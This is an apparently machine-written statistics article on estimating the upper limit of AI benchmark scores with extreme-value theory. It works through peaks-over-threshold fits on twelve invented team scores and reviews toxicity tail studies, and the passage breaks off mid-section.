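# Estimating the upper endpoint of AI benchmark scores with extreme-value theory

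## What an upper endpoint is and how extreme-value theory models it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. The score depends on both the model and the evaluators, who write the prompts, decide which tools the model may use, build the software around it (the scaffolding), set the number of attempts, and sometimes train the model further. They call this work elicitation. No team tries everything, so a reported score is rarely the best the model could have done.

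Suppose twelve teams each try to get the best result they can from the same model on a benchmark of 200 questions, and they score 78, 76, 75, 73, 72, 70, 68, 65, 61, 58, 52 and 45 percent. These numbers are made up, but a spread like this is plausible. A regulator might want to know how much higher than 78 percent the model could score, and whether it could reach 90.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers one way to answer. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. It rests on the fact that the top of a great many distributions, whatever they look like lower down, comes close to one small family of curves. The analyst fits such a curve to the best scores and, if the fitted curve comes to an end, reads off the value where it does. That value is the upper endpoint: the lowest value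 that a random quantity can never exceed. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, define it as

x^F = sup{x : F(x) < 1},

where F(x) is the probability that a draw comes out at x or below. For some distributions, such as the normal, the endpoint is infinite.

### Four limits on a score

A benchmark's "ceiling" can mean any of four limits. The simplest is the cap, the highest score the scale allows, which is 100 percent here and does not need to be estimated.

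Errors in the answer key can lower the practical maximum. If the key is wrong on 8 of the 200 questions, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 96 percent. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that even the best hypothetical model might never reach 100 percent because of limitations in the dataset. However, a model that has memorised the key can exceed this limit by reproducing the key's errors.

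Another limit is the highest score this model could reach under any elicitation. The regulator presumably wants to know this limit, but it is the hardest of the four to determine. If "any elicitation" includes training the model on the 200 answers, the limit may be the cap. It is informative only once someone has fixed what the teams are allowed to do, and even then nobody can observe it directly.

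Extreme-value theory instead estimates the endpoint of the distribution from which these teams' scores come. We treat the twelve teams as a sample from a population of teams with certain skills, budgets and habits. The endpoint is the limit of what that population could score. Apart from lucky guesses, it cannot be higher than the model's own limit, but it may be far lower if all the teams share a blind spot. The endpoint changes with the kind of team, even if the model stays the same.

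A public competition described in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In it, 4,355 teams tuned one 30-billion-parameter model to solve nine kinds of reasoning puzzle. The median score was 0.85. Patel, an entrant who scored about the same, argues that this was the ceiling for anyone who tried to teach the model to search for answers step by step. The winning team reached 0.92 by having the model memorise a precomputed catalogue of candidate answers and check them. An endpoint estimated only from teams using the step-by-step method would have reflected the limit of that method and been too low for the model.

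A cluster of good scores is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) warns against a similar inference across models: when the leading models bunch together at a low score, the benchmark may have stopped separating them, but that doesn't mean the task is solved. The twelve teams' top three scores lie within three points of each other, but that closeness alone doesn't show that the model's limit is near 78.

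### The limit theorems

Take n independent draws from one distribution F and keep only the largest. As n grows the maximum moves up towards the endpoint, so its distribution has no useful limit unless one shifts and rescales it along the way. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, worked out what the limit can be. Write M_n for the largest of the n draws, and suppose that subtracting some number d_n from it and dividing by a positive scale c_n gives a quantity whose distribution settles down as n grows:

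P[(M_n − d_n)/c_n ≤ x] → G(x).

Unless the limit G puts all its probability on a single point, it must belong to what is now the generalized extreme-value (GEV) family. The result does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It is weaker in one respect, since it does not guarantee that a limit exists.

In the notation of Northrop and Attalides (2015), in *Posterior Propriety in Bayesian Extreme Value Analyses Using Reference Priors*, the GEV distribution function is

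G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ sets the location and σ > 0 the scale. The shape parameter ξ, which many papers write as γ, determines how the tail ends. When ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.

The sign of ξ separates three types of tail. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, in which the probability of very large values falls off as a power of the value and there is no endpoint. Wealth and insurance losses are the usual examples. A ξ of zero gives the Gumbel type, whose domain of attraction includes the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions. A negative ξ gives the Weibull type, which is short-tailed and always has a finite endpoint.

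The GEV family suits data that come in blocks, such as the fastest time in each year's race. The twelve teams form a single block with a single maximum, and one number cannot settle three parameters. A second theorem, due to Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan (1974) and James Pickands (1975), makes use of more of the sample. Choose a high threshold u and consider only the exceedances, meaning the observations above it. As u rises towards the endpoint, the distribution of the excess y = X − u approaches the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD),

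H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ),

provided again that a limit exists. When ξ = 0 this is the exponential distribution, 1 − exp(−y/σ_u). Fitting a GPD to everything above a chosen threshold goes by the name of peaks over threshold.

The distributions in the two theorems have the same ξ. Their scales differ because the GPD's scale depends on the threshold u: σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ). When ξ is negative, the scale shrinks as the threshold rises because less room is left below the upper endpoint.

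The endpoint formulas come straight out of these expressions. Under the GPD, the chance that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ). If ξ is below zero, this chance reaches zero when 1 + ξy/σ_u = 0, that is, at y = −σ_u/ξ. Adding the threshold back gives an endpoint of

u − σ_u/ξ for the GPD, and by the same reasoning μ − σ/ξ for the GEV.

Substituting the relation between the scales shows that the two are the same number. (Authors often drop the subscript and write the GPD endpoint as u − σ/ξ.)

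The estimated endpoint is sensitive to the shape ξ because the formula divides by it. With a threshold of 60 and a scale of 10, a shape of −0.5 puts the endpoint at 80, and a shape of −0.25 puts it at 100. A shape of −0.2 puts it at 110, which no percentage score can reach, and −0.1 puts it at 160. As ξ approaches zero from below, the endpoint goes to infinity. An error of a tenth or two in the shape can therefore move the estimated endpoint from just above the best team's score to above 100, even though the same error would hardly affect a prediction of the next team's score.

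### How thinly scores can lie near the end

One distribution allows all of this to be worked out exactly. Measure scores so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the endpoint is 1, and suppose that the chance of scoring above x is

P(X > x) = (1 − x)^α.

Fraga Alves and colleagues use the same distribution as a test case in their simulations. Now fix a threshold u. Among the scores above it, the share that exceed it by more than y is

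[(1 − u − y)/(1 − u)]^α = [1 − y/(1 − u)]^α.

This has the same form as the GPD expression (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ). The exponents match if ξ = −1/α, and the brackets then match if σ_u = (1 − u)/α. So the excesses follow a GPD exactly at every threshold, and the endpoint formula gives u + (1 − u) = 1, as it should.

The exponent α controls how many teams score close to the upper endpoint. The table shows the share of teams in the top fifth and top tenth of the range, and the median position of the best team when 12 or 1,000 teams take part.

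| α | ξ | Share above 0.8 | Share above 0.9 | Best of 12 (median) | Best of 1,000 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 20% | 10% | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.44 | 0.77 |

With α = 1 the scores are uniform, and the best of twelve teams will usually come within about six percent of the endpoint. With α = 5 the best of twelve typically gets less than halfway there, and even the best of a thousand falls short by almost a quarter of the range. An even chance of seeing at least one team in the top tenth of the range requires 7 teams if α is 1, 69 if it is 2, and roughly 69,000 if it is 5.

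The calculation can also be run backwards, from the best score to the endpoint. Suppose the scores start at 0 and the best of twelve is 78, which is a typical best result. Then the endpoint is about 83 if α = 1, about 102 if α = 2 and about 178 if α = 5. The last two are impossible for a percentage, but they show how much the inferred endpoint depends on the shape α. A top score alone therefore gives very little information about the endpoint, and the shape has to be estimated from how the other scores are spaced.

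The formula allows values of ξ below −1, but they are odd in practice. Northrop and Attalides point out that the density then rises without limit towards the endpoint, so the very highest scores would be the most common in the tail. They also note that the standard large-sample theory for maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting these models, requires ξ > −1/2, which means α > 2 in the example. The theory therefore doesn't cover the cases in which observations near the endpoint are most plentiful and the endpoint is easiest to locate.

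### A finite endpoint with ξ = 0

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so its distribution always has a finite endpoint. This rules out a positive ξ, because the Fréchet type has no finite endpoint, but ξ can be either negative or zero. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013) discusses distributions that have a finite endpoint and still belong to the Gumbel type, where ξ = 0. In one example, the probability of exceeding x is exp{−(x^F − x)^(−β)} for x below the endpoint x^F, with β > 0.

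If the endpoint is 1, β = 1, and only scores above 0 are kept, as a comparison with the table requires, the chance of exceeding x is exp{−x/(1 − x)}. About one team in 8,000 then scores above 0.9, compared with one in 100,000 when α = 5. The order reverses closer to the endpoint, where the chance of a score above 0.99 is about 10^(−43), compared with 10^(−10) when α = 5. For any α, a tail of the form (1 − x)^α is thicker than this one close enough to the endpoint.

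A peaks-over-threshold analysis could hardly detect such an endpoint. Above a threshold of 0.9, the excesses look nearly exponential, with a mean a little under 0.01, although the endpoint is 0.1 above the threshold. A good fit would give a ξ close to zero and an endpoint that is either infinite or far from the true value, and no realistic amount of extra data would fix this. This is one reason to doubt that we can estimate a bound on scores just because one exists.

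### What the models assume

Both theorems assume independent draws from a single distribution. Both also describe a limit, so using them requires enough data in the tail for the limit to be a fair approximation. With only a handful of elicitation teams, all of these conditions are hard to meet.

Teams generally borrow from one another, so their scores are not independent. In the contest that Patel describes, the winner of a separate prize for reproducible methods used much the same approach as Patel and got the same 0.85, and Patel's best run on the hidden test started from that team's published recipe. Patel also describes how a team could add a little random noise to the 12,010 weight tensors of someone else's shared submission and submit the result as new. Such copying makes the sample look larger than it is. It also clusters scores just below that of the best shared recipe, so a model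 fitted to them will tend to place the upper endpoint only slightly above them.

The assumption of a single distribution is even harder to defend, because teams differ in money and skill, and occasionally one has a new idea. Patel reports that 66 teams cleared 0.87 and 7 cleared 0.88. If the count had kept falling by a factor of about nine for each 0.01 increase in score, we would have expected about 0.08 teams at 0.90 or above, and fewer if the tail was short. Two teams reached 0.90, including the one with the memorised catalogue. Seven teams are not many to base a rate on, but the discrepancy is large, as we would expect if the leaders came from a different population from the rest.

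How teams get into the sample can also bias the estimate. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) rejects one well-known list of supercentenarians for statistical purposes, partly because record-holders are more likely than others to appear on such lists, and nobody can quantify this bias to correct for it. Public benchmark results surely have a similar bias, since a team with a poor score has little reason to publish it. The remedy in both fields is to decide in advance who will be included. A benchmark study could, for instance, commission twelve teams and record all twelve results.

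Fraga Alves and colleagues state the usual condition that the number k of top observations used in the fit should grow without bound while its share of the whole sample approaches zero. Twelve scores are too few to come close to meeting both requirements. Using all twelve means treating a score of 45 as part of the tail, while using only the top three leaves three numbers to determine two parameters. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) describes the same compromise for repeated runs of an optimisation program, where a threshold further into the tail reduces bias but leaves fewer observations for the fit, although running the program again can provide more.

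A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate of ξ from twelve scores is. For ξ > −1/2, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses this large-sample formula to plan sample sizes. If the true shape is −0.2 and all twelve scores count as exceedances, the standard error is 0.23. An interval of two standard errors either way runs from about −0.66 to 0.26, which includes all three types of tail. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 256 exceedances. The formula is unreliable for samples as small as twelve, but there is no reason to think the true standard error is smaller.

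Benchmark scores bring two further complications. First, scores on a 200-question test move in steps of half a percentage point. The theorem for maxima does not apply to a distribution with a positive probability of hitting its highest value exactly, so the GEV and GPD can only describe a smoothed version of the scores. Second, the scores are noisy. If a team's method would get 75 percent of such questions right in the long run, its score on 200 of them has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of twelve results is probably partly due to luck. A team with at least some chance of getting each question right also has a tiny chance of scoring 100, which makes 100 the endpoint of the measured scores. However, the regulator cares about the endpoint of the teams' underlying success rates, which nobody observes.

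### Has anyone done this with elicitation teams?

A search of preprints found no published fit of the GEV or the GPD to the scores that different teams elicited from one model, though company reports or blog posts may contain one. Several related analyses exist, but most of them use far more data or estimate something less demanding.

*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) comes closest to showing the method at its best. It studies image retrieval, where a system must find the right picture in a gallery that can include 100 million irrelevant ones. The paper fits a GPD to the highest similarity scores from a random 5 percent of the irrelevant pictures, then extrapolates to the full gallery. On its main benchmark, the estimates of accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, were off by 0.005 on average, while the uncorrected small-sample results were 0.08 to 0.13 too high. But 5 percent of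 100 million is still 5 million random draws from one known pool, and the paper only had to estimate the probability of exceeding a given score, not the endpoint.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a straight line to the ten highest elicitation scores from an evaluation, relating each score to the logarithm of the chance of exceeding it, and uses the line to forecast how extreme the scores will get as the number of queries grows. This amounts to assuming the Gumbel type, which removes the need to estimate ξ but also means that the fitted line has no upper endpoint. The paper acknowledges that forecasts from ten values are sensitive to which queries the evaluation happened to include. Zhou does estimate ξ for language models, but from the toxicity of their replies to thousands of prompts, and requires at least 500 exceedances before relying on a shape estimate.

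Others have estimated ceilings for AI systems without extreme-value theory. *UpBench* (2025) fits a three-parameter curve to an AI agent's success rate after one, two and three attempts, and obtains a maximum of 0.57. Fitting three parameters to three points leaves no data to check the curve. *UpBench* also describes the problem as highly ill-conditioned, meaning that quite different ceilings can produce almost indistinguishable curves.

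Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt at the regulator's question in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they try to estimate the score of the best possible prompt. They break prompts into small units of instruction, each of which measurably changes the model's behaviour. From the number of units that turned up only once or twice, they estimate how many useful units their search has missed, using a method ecologists use to count unseen species. They then extrapolate the gain from the missing units. Predictions of further improvement made midway through a search were within about 5 percent. They state that the bound applies to what their own search procedure has yet to draw, not to what any procedure could find. They also acknowledge that an unseen unit might have an unexpectedly large effect, and that ruling this out would require assumptions about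 the tail of the unit values. They tried to model that tail by fitting a Pareto distribution to the largest values they had observed, but the fit degenerated.

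## Twelve teams on one benchmark: a peaks-over-threshold fit

The twelve scores (78, 76, 75, 73, 72, 70, 68, 65, 61, 58, 52 and 45 percent) are invented, so there is no true endpoint to compare an estimate with. They still show how the method behaves on a sample of the size that an elicitation study could collect, and the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

Five teams scored above the threshold of 70, by 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 points, which gives k = 5 exceedances. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways of picking a threshold and suggests a minimum of about 20 exceedances for any fit, however large the full sample. With only twelve teams, no threshold can meet that minimum.

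### Reducing the fit to one unknown

The likelihood of a pair of values (σ, ξ) is the density that the GPD with those values gives to each observed excess, multiplied together over all the excesses. Maximum likelihood chooses the pair that makes this product largest. Since the regulator wants the endpoint, it helps to replace the scale σ by τ = −σ/ξ, the distance from the threshold to the endpoint. The endpoint is then 70 + τ, and for negative ξ the density of an excess y is

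f(y) = [1/(|ξ|τ)] · (1 − y/τ)^(1/|ξ| − 1), for y between 0 and τ.

Taking logarithms and averaging over the five excesses gives the log-likelihood per observation,

ℓ(τ, ξ) = −log|ξ| − log τ + (1/|ξ| − 1) · m(τ),

where m(τ) is the mean of log(1 − y/τ). Every term in that mean is the logarithm of a number below 1, so m(τ) is negative.

Now hold τ fixed and look for the best ξ. The derivative of ℓ with respect to |ξ| is −1/|ξ| − m(τ)/|ξ|², which is zero when

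|ξ| = −m(τ).

Each candidate endpoint therefore comes with its own best shape. Substituting that shape back leaves a function of τ alone:

ℓ_p(τ) = −log|ξ| − log τ − 1 + |ξ|.

This is the profile log-likelihood, the highest log-likelihood attainable for each fixed endpoint. It reduces a search over two parameters to a curve that one can tabulate. Smith and Weissman give the same reduction in *Extreme Values*, with slightly different symbols.

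If the endpoint is 80, for example, τ is 10 and the five values of 1 − y/τ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Their logarithms average −0.76, so the best-fitting shape is −0.76. The log-likelihood per observation is then 0.27 − 2.30 − 1 + 0.76 = −2.27.

### The curve has no peak

The table repeats this calculation for other endpoints. Its last column compares the joint likelihood of all five excesses under each endpoint with their joint likelihood under an endpoint of 100.

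| Endpoint | Best ξ | Log-likelihood per observation | Likelihood relative to an endpoint of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.01 | −1.96 | −1.79 | 34 |
| 78.1 | −1.49 | −2.00 | 12 |
| 78.5 | −1.13 | −2.13 | 6.2 |
| 79 | −0.95 | −2.20 | 4.5 |
| 80 | −0.76 | −2.27 | 3.1 |
| 82 | −0.56 | −2.35 | 2.1 |
| 85 | −0.41 | −2.40 | 1.6 |
| 90 | −0.28 | −2.45 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −0.18 | −2.50 | 1 |
| 120 | −0.10 | −2.53 | 0.86 |
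| None | 0 | −2.57 | 0.70 |

The likelihood rises all the way up the table and grows without limit as the endpoint approaches 78, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate.

The top score causes the spike. When ξ is below −1, the exponent 1/|ξ| − 1 is negative and the density goes to infinity at the endpoint. A fit can therefore place the endpoint just above the best observation and give that observation an arbitrarily high density. Moving the endpoint from 80 to 78.01 multiplies the density at the top score by about 21 and halves the product of the other four densities, so the likelihood rises roughly tenfold. Belzile and Davison note that the profile likelihood of the GPD goes to infinity at the sample maximum for any set of excesses, so the spike is not evidence about AI models or teams.

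The spike is usually harmless when there is plenty of data. If the true shape parameter is not too negative, the curve then also has a rounded peak some way from the spike, and analysts take that peak as their estimate. The curve for the five excesses has no such peak.

The profile likelihood is nearly flat away from the spike. An endpoint of 80 is only about three times as likely as an endpoint of 100, and a tail with no endpoint has only a slightly lower likelihood than one ending at 100. Statisticians usually form a 95 percent interval by keeping every value whose likelihood is at least 15 percent of the maximum, but that rule can't be applied when the maximum is infinite. If we ignored the spike and used the likelihood at 80 as the maximum, the rule would keep every higher endpoint, including an infinite one.

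A lower threshold makes the curve steeper but doesn't remove the spike at 78. With the threshold at 60 there are nine exceedances, and an endpoint of 80 is about ten times as well supported as one of 100. But the extra information comes from teams that scored 61, 65, 68 and 70, and it is relevant to the endpoint only if the GPD holds for scores that low. The endpoint estimate would then depend on how mediocre results are spaced.

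### The answer follows the shape

Suppose instead that the analyst knew the shape and had only to estimate the endpoint. For a fixed ξ, the best τ solves

(1/|ξ| − 1) · mean of 1/(τ − y) = 1/(|ξ|τ),

except at ξ = −1, where the GPD is a uniform distribution and the best τ is simply the largest excess. The five excesses then give an endpoint of 78 if ξ = −1, about 81 if ξ = −0.5, about 95 if ξ = −0.2 and about 119 if ξ = −0.1.

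A cruder calculation shows why the range is so wide. The mean of a GPD is σ/(1 − ξ), and the mean of the five excesses is 4.8. Setting the two equal gives

τ ≈ 4.8 × (1 + 1/|ξ|).

The data determine the 4.8 fairly well. The only other unknown in the formula is the shape, and when |ξ| is small, halving it almost doubles the distance to the endpoint. For the same four shapes, this version gives endpoints of 79.6, 84.4, 98.8 and 122.8, which are a little higher than the maximum likelihood estimates but follow the same pattern.

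The scores hardly help to choose between the shapes. With the best-fitting endpoint for each, the likelihood is only twice as high for a shape of −0.5 as for −0.2. Yet a shape of −0.5 implies a model that is nearly at its limit, while −0.2 implies one that could answer almost the whole benchmark. This comparison does not yet allow for the sampling noise in each score.

### When the standard theory holds

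Standard maximum likelihood theory assumes that the set of possible observations does not depend on the parameters. The GPD breaks this assumption whenever ξ is negative, because its upper endpoint then depends on the parameters. The likelihood is zero for any trial value of τ below the largest excess.

Richard Smith worked out the consequences for a broad class of such models in 1985. In *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions* (1987), he studied the GPD fitted to excesses over a threshold and gave new results for estimating an endpoint. How the estimate behaves depends on how densely observations cluster near the endpoint.

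When ξ is above −1/2, few observations fall near the end and the usual results survive. The estimates are approximately normal in large samples, and the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√k. Smith and Weissman give the large-sample covariance matrix of the estimates of σ and ξ as

(1 + ξ)/k × [2σ², −σ; −σ, 1 + ξ],

with the two rows separated by a semicolon. The bottom-right entry yields the standard error of the shape, (1 + ξ)/√k.

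When ξ is between −1/2 and −1, a maximum-likelihood estimate still exists in large samples, but its errors are not normal and do not shrink at the usual rate. The chance that an excess lands within a distance δ of the end is (δ/τ)^(1/|ξ|). Setting this chance equal to 1/k gives the typical gap between the largest of k excesses and the end, which is about τ/k^|ξ|. When |ξ| is larger than 1/2, this gap shrinks faster than 1/√k, so the largest observation alone locates the endpoint more precisely than the standard theory implies. For ξ = −0.75 and k = 100, the gap is about 3 percent of τ, whereas 1/√k is 10 percent.

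Below −1 the infinite spike leaves no finite maximum to find.

Fitted shapes do sometimes fall in the awkward range. In *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*, Erofeev, Nadiga and Timofeyev (2026) simulated a chaotic model of four competing species and fitted each GEV distribution to between 50,000 and 200,000 block maxima. For the original system, the fitted shapes ran from −0.86 to −1.11. Their bootstrap intervals were mostly a few hundredths wide, but Erofeev and colleagues warn that near −1 such intervals may cover the true value less often than the nominal 95 percent. The standard theory doesn't hold there even with very large samples.

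### What the standard error means for the endpoint

Suppose the true shape is −0.2, well within the range where the theory holds. With five exceedances, the standard error of ξ is 0.8/√5, or about 0.36. The interval of two standard errors on either side runs from −0.92 to 0.52, which is even wider than the one for all twelve scores. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 256 exceedances, which means more than 600 teams if only five in twelve clear the threshold.

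The covariance matrix also gives a standard error for the endpoint itself. Writing the endpoint as u − σ/ξ and applying the delta method (which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate) leads to

standard error of the endpoint ≈ τ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ) / (|ξ|√k).

With ξ = −0.2 and an endpoint of 95, so that τ = 25, the standard error of the estimated endpoint is about 35 points for five exceedances. With 256 exceedances, the standard error of the shape is 0.05, but that of the endpoint is still almost 5 points, which is enough to matter to a regulator asking whether a model could pass 90. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 6,000 exceedances.

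The formula's standard error for the endpoint also shrinks to zero as ξ approaches −1/2, where the usual theory stops applying. A shape estimate of −0.49 from five scores would therefore give a tiny but unreliable standard error.

Smith and Weissman give a real example of how misleading such an interval can be, even with many more data points. They fit a GEV distribution to the highest flood in each of 92 years at Hartford, Connecticut. The estimated shape is −0.26 with a standard error of 0.06, which is good evidence of a finite endpoint under the model. The estimated endpoint is 33.2 feet with a standard error of 2.6, which makes the usual 95 percent interval 28.1 to 38.3 feet. But the river had already reached 30 feet, so the data rule out the part of the interval below that height.

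Their Bayesian analysis of the same floods gives an interval of 30.8 to 48.6 feet. It doesn't fall below the largest recorded flood, and it extends much further upwards because the likelihood falls steeply on the low side and slowly on the high side. The profile likelihood for the twelve scores is even more lopsided in the same direction, so a symmetric "plus or minus" interval around the endpoint is unsuitable in both cases.

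### Getting round the spike

The most common fix is to forbid shape parameters below −1. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) recommend this restriction in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, along with a check on whether the fit is on the boundary. For the five excesses, the restricted maximum is on the boundary, at ξ = −1 and τ = 8. This gives a uniform distribution between 70 and 78, so the estimated endpoint is exactly 78.

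Under the fitted model, no team can ever beat the best of these twelve, which is implausible. Even if the scores above 70 were uniform, the largest of five draws would on average reach only five sixths of the way from 70 to the endpoint. Correcting for this raises the estimated endpoint to 79.6.

A fit on the boundary is not good evidence of a hard limit either. In one test of the software, Belzile and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples with about 20 exceedances each from a gamma distribution, which has no upper endpoint. For some samples, the best fit was still at ξ = −1. Results in those cases differed between packages. Two correctly returned −1, another stopped at a built-in limit above −1, and many searched past −1 and reported values that were not true maxima. An analyst who fits the twelve scores with standard software may therefore get an endpoint that looks definite but reflects where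 the program stopped.

The infinite density comes from treating a score of 78 as exactly 78.000. Scores come in half-point steps, so another approach is to replace the density at 78 with the probability of falling between 77.75 and 78.25, and to do the same for the other scores. No probability exceeds 1, so the likelihood is now finite. But it still peaks with the endpoint at the best score's upper rounding limit, 78.25, where it is about nine times as high as at 100.

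Cheng and Traylor (1995), in *Nonregular Maximum-Likelihood Problems*, discuss distributions with infinite spikes and report that methods based on spacings still give efficient estimates. These methods use the gaps between neighbouring observations. A fitted distribution assigns a probability to each gap, including the gap from the largest observation to the endpoint, and the estimate is the distribution that maximises the product of these probabilities. Placing the endpoint at the best score makes the last gap, and therefore the product, zero, so the estimate avoids the spike. For the five excesses, this gives a shape of −0.95 and an endpoint of 79.8. Fixing the shape at −0.2 moves the endpoint to about 100 but reduces the product by a factor of only 1.4.

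Analysts can also fit the GPD by matching averages instead of using likelihood. The method of moments chooses the GPD with the same mean and variance as the five excesses. Its endpoint is 77.96, below a score that one team has already achieved. Probability-weighted moments are averages that give more weight to the smaller excesses. They are linear in the observations, and Belzile and Davison say the method performs well in small samples. Here it gives an endpoint of 78.8.

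| Method | ξ | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, unrestricted | None | None |
| Maximum likelihood with ξ ≥ −1 | −1 | 78 |
| Maximum likelihood with half-point intervals | −1.44 | 78.25 |
| Product of spacings | −0.95 | 79.8 |
| Moments | −1.52 | 77.96 |
| Probability-weighted moments | −1.2 | 78.8 |

All the methods in this table respond to the same feature of the same five excesses, which sit slightly high in their range, so their estimates are not independent support for an endpoint between 78 and 80. The excesses have a mean of 4.8, whereas a uniform distribution from 0 to 8 would have a mean of 4. If the team with 72 had scored 70.5 and the team with 73 had scored 71, the excesses would be 8, 6, 5, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 4.1, and the probability-weighted estimate of the shape would rise from −1.2 to −0.05. The estimated endpoint would go from 78.8, just above the best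 score, to about 156, far beyond the cap. Both score changes are two points or less, well within the noise of a 200-question test.

 

Some fits constrain the endpoint to stay away from the data. *permApprox* (2026) uses the GPD to compute very small p-values, and an endpoint below the observed test statistic would make the p-value exactly zero, so its fit forces the endpoint to exceed that statistic by a set offset. This is reasonable when the aim is a positive tail probability. For the twelve scores it would be circular, because the offset would determine the estimate. The likelihood falls steadily as the endpoint moves away from 78, so an offset of 0.1 gives an endpoint of 78.1 and an offset of 2 gives 80. A prior on ξ also keeps the fit off the spike, but the prior then needs to be justified.

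### Forcing the shape below zero

The opposite failure is an estimate of ξ at or above zero, which implies that scores have no upper endpoint, even though a percentage must have one. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, study a similar case. When a neural network approximates a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, its error has a finite maximum, but standard estimators often return a positive ξ. They built an estimator that can't fail in this way.

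Their method first estimates the endpoint with a formula from Fraga Alves and colleagues that doesn't require the shape. It then computes the shape as the mean of log(1 − y/τ), with τ taken from the first step. The profile likelihood used the same expression to find the best ξ for each endpoint. Every logarithm is negative, so the estimated shape is negative too.

Junike and Oesting tested the method on a network that prices stock options. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and used the 270 largest errors in each set. The estimated chance of an error above about a third of a cent was 0.26 percent, and the true chance was 0.25 percent. The estimates stayed accurate for errors as rare as one in 10,000 contracts, which is still within the range of the data. They were unreliable for rarer errors, which Junike and Oesting attribute to uncertainty about the endpoint. Even with 270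 exceedances, then, the method did poorly close to the limit, which is the region that matters for estimating a benchmark's ceiling.

Fitting the twelve scores with k = 5 gives an endpoint of 82.8 and a shape of −0.51. With k = 4 the endpoint is 80.8, and with k = 6 it is 86.4. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses the same endpoint formula because estimates of a negative ξ can be unstable in small samples, and it sets k to the square root of the sample size. For twelve teams that is about 3, which gives an endpoint of 79.1. The estimate therefore varies by about seven points depending on k, which can't be determined from the data.

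The constraint rules out an infinite endpoint, but it doesn't keep the endpoint below 100. A shape of −0.05 satisfies it and can put the endpoint far above the cap. The constraint also doesn't affect the spike, which comes from shapes that are too negative. It adds no information about where the endpoint is, because in this method that information comes entirely from the first step.

A negative estimate is also weaker evidence of a nearby limit than it looks. Belzile and Davison point out that the excesses of normally distributed data approach their limiting shape of zero so slowly that the fitted shape is, in practice, negative. A normal distribution has no endpoint, but a GPD fitted to its largest values usually has one. The fit would therefore usually give a finite endpoint even if the teams' scores were normally distributed well below 100.

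## Toxicity scores capped at 1: pile-up, noise and sample size

The fit to the twelve scores failed partly because there was too little data. In June 2026, Zhou published peaks-over-threshold fits to language-model scores with up to 1,500 exceedances per model, and even with that much data, three apparent findings turned out to be false.

Zhou tested whether the shape parameter ξ can separate models that look equally toxic on average. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for testing toxic output. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean more toxic text rather than better performance, but the mathematics of the upper tail is the same as for a benchmark.

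Before the full run, Zhou set five checks for comparing a pair of models. The first two require the models to be practically equal in mean score and in the mean of their worst tenth, since otherwise a difference in shape may add nothing new. Each model must also have at least 500 exceedances, and the GPD must pass the Anderson–Darling test, a goodness-of-fit test that gives extra weight to the tails. Finally, the estimate of ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down. A pair that passed all five would count as different only if the 95 percent intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

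### A difference of 0.28 that vanished

In a pilot, Zhou ran Qwen on 2,000 prompts, once normally and three times with random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. A threshold at the 95th percentile left 100 exceedances per condition. The estimated shape rose by 0.28, from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, which differed by only 0.009.

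The GPD had passed the goodness-of-fit test in all four pilot conditions, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. But the test only checks whether the fitted GPD is compatible with the exceedances, and many quite different GPDs are compatible with 100 exceedances. For the same reason, a GPD fitted to the five exceedances in the constructed example would pass almost any goodness-of-fit test. The wide intervals for the two shapes (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) were a better warning than the test.

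### Scores piled up near 1

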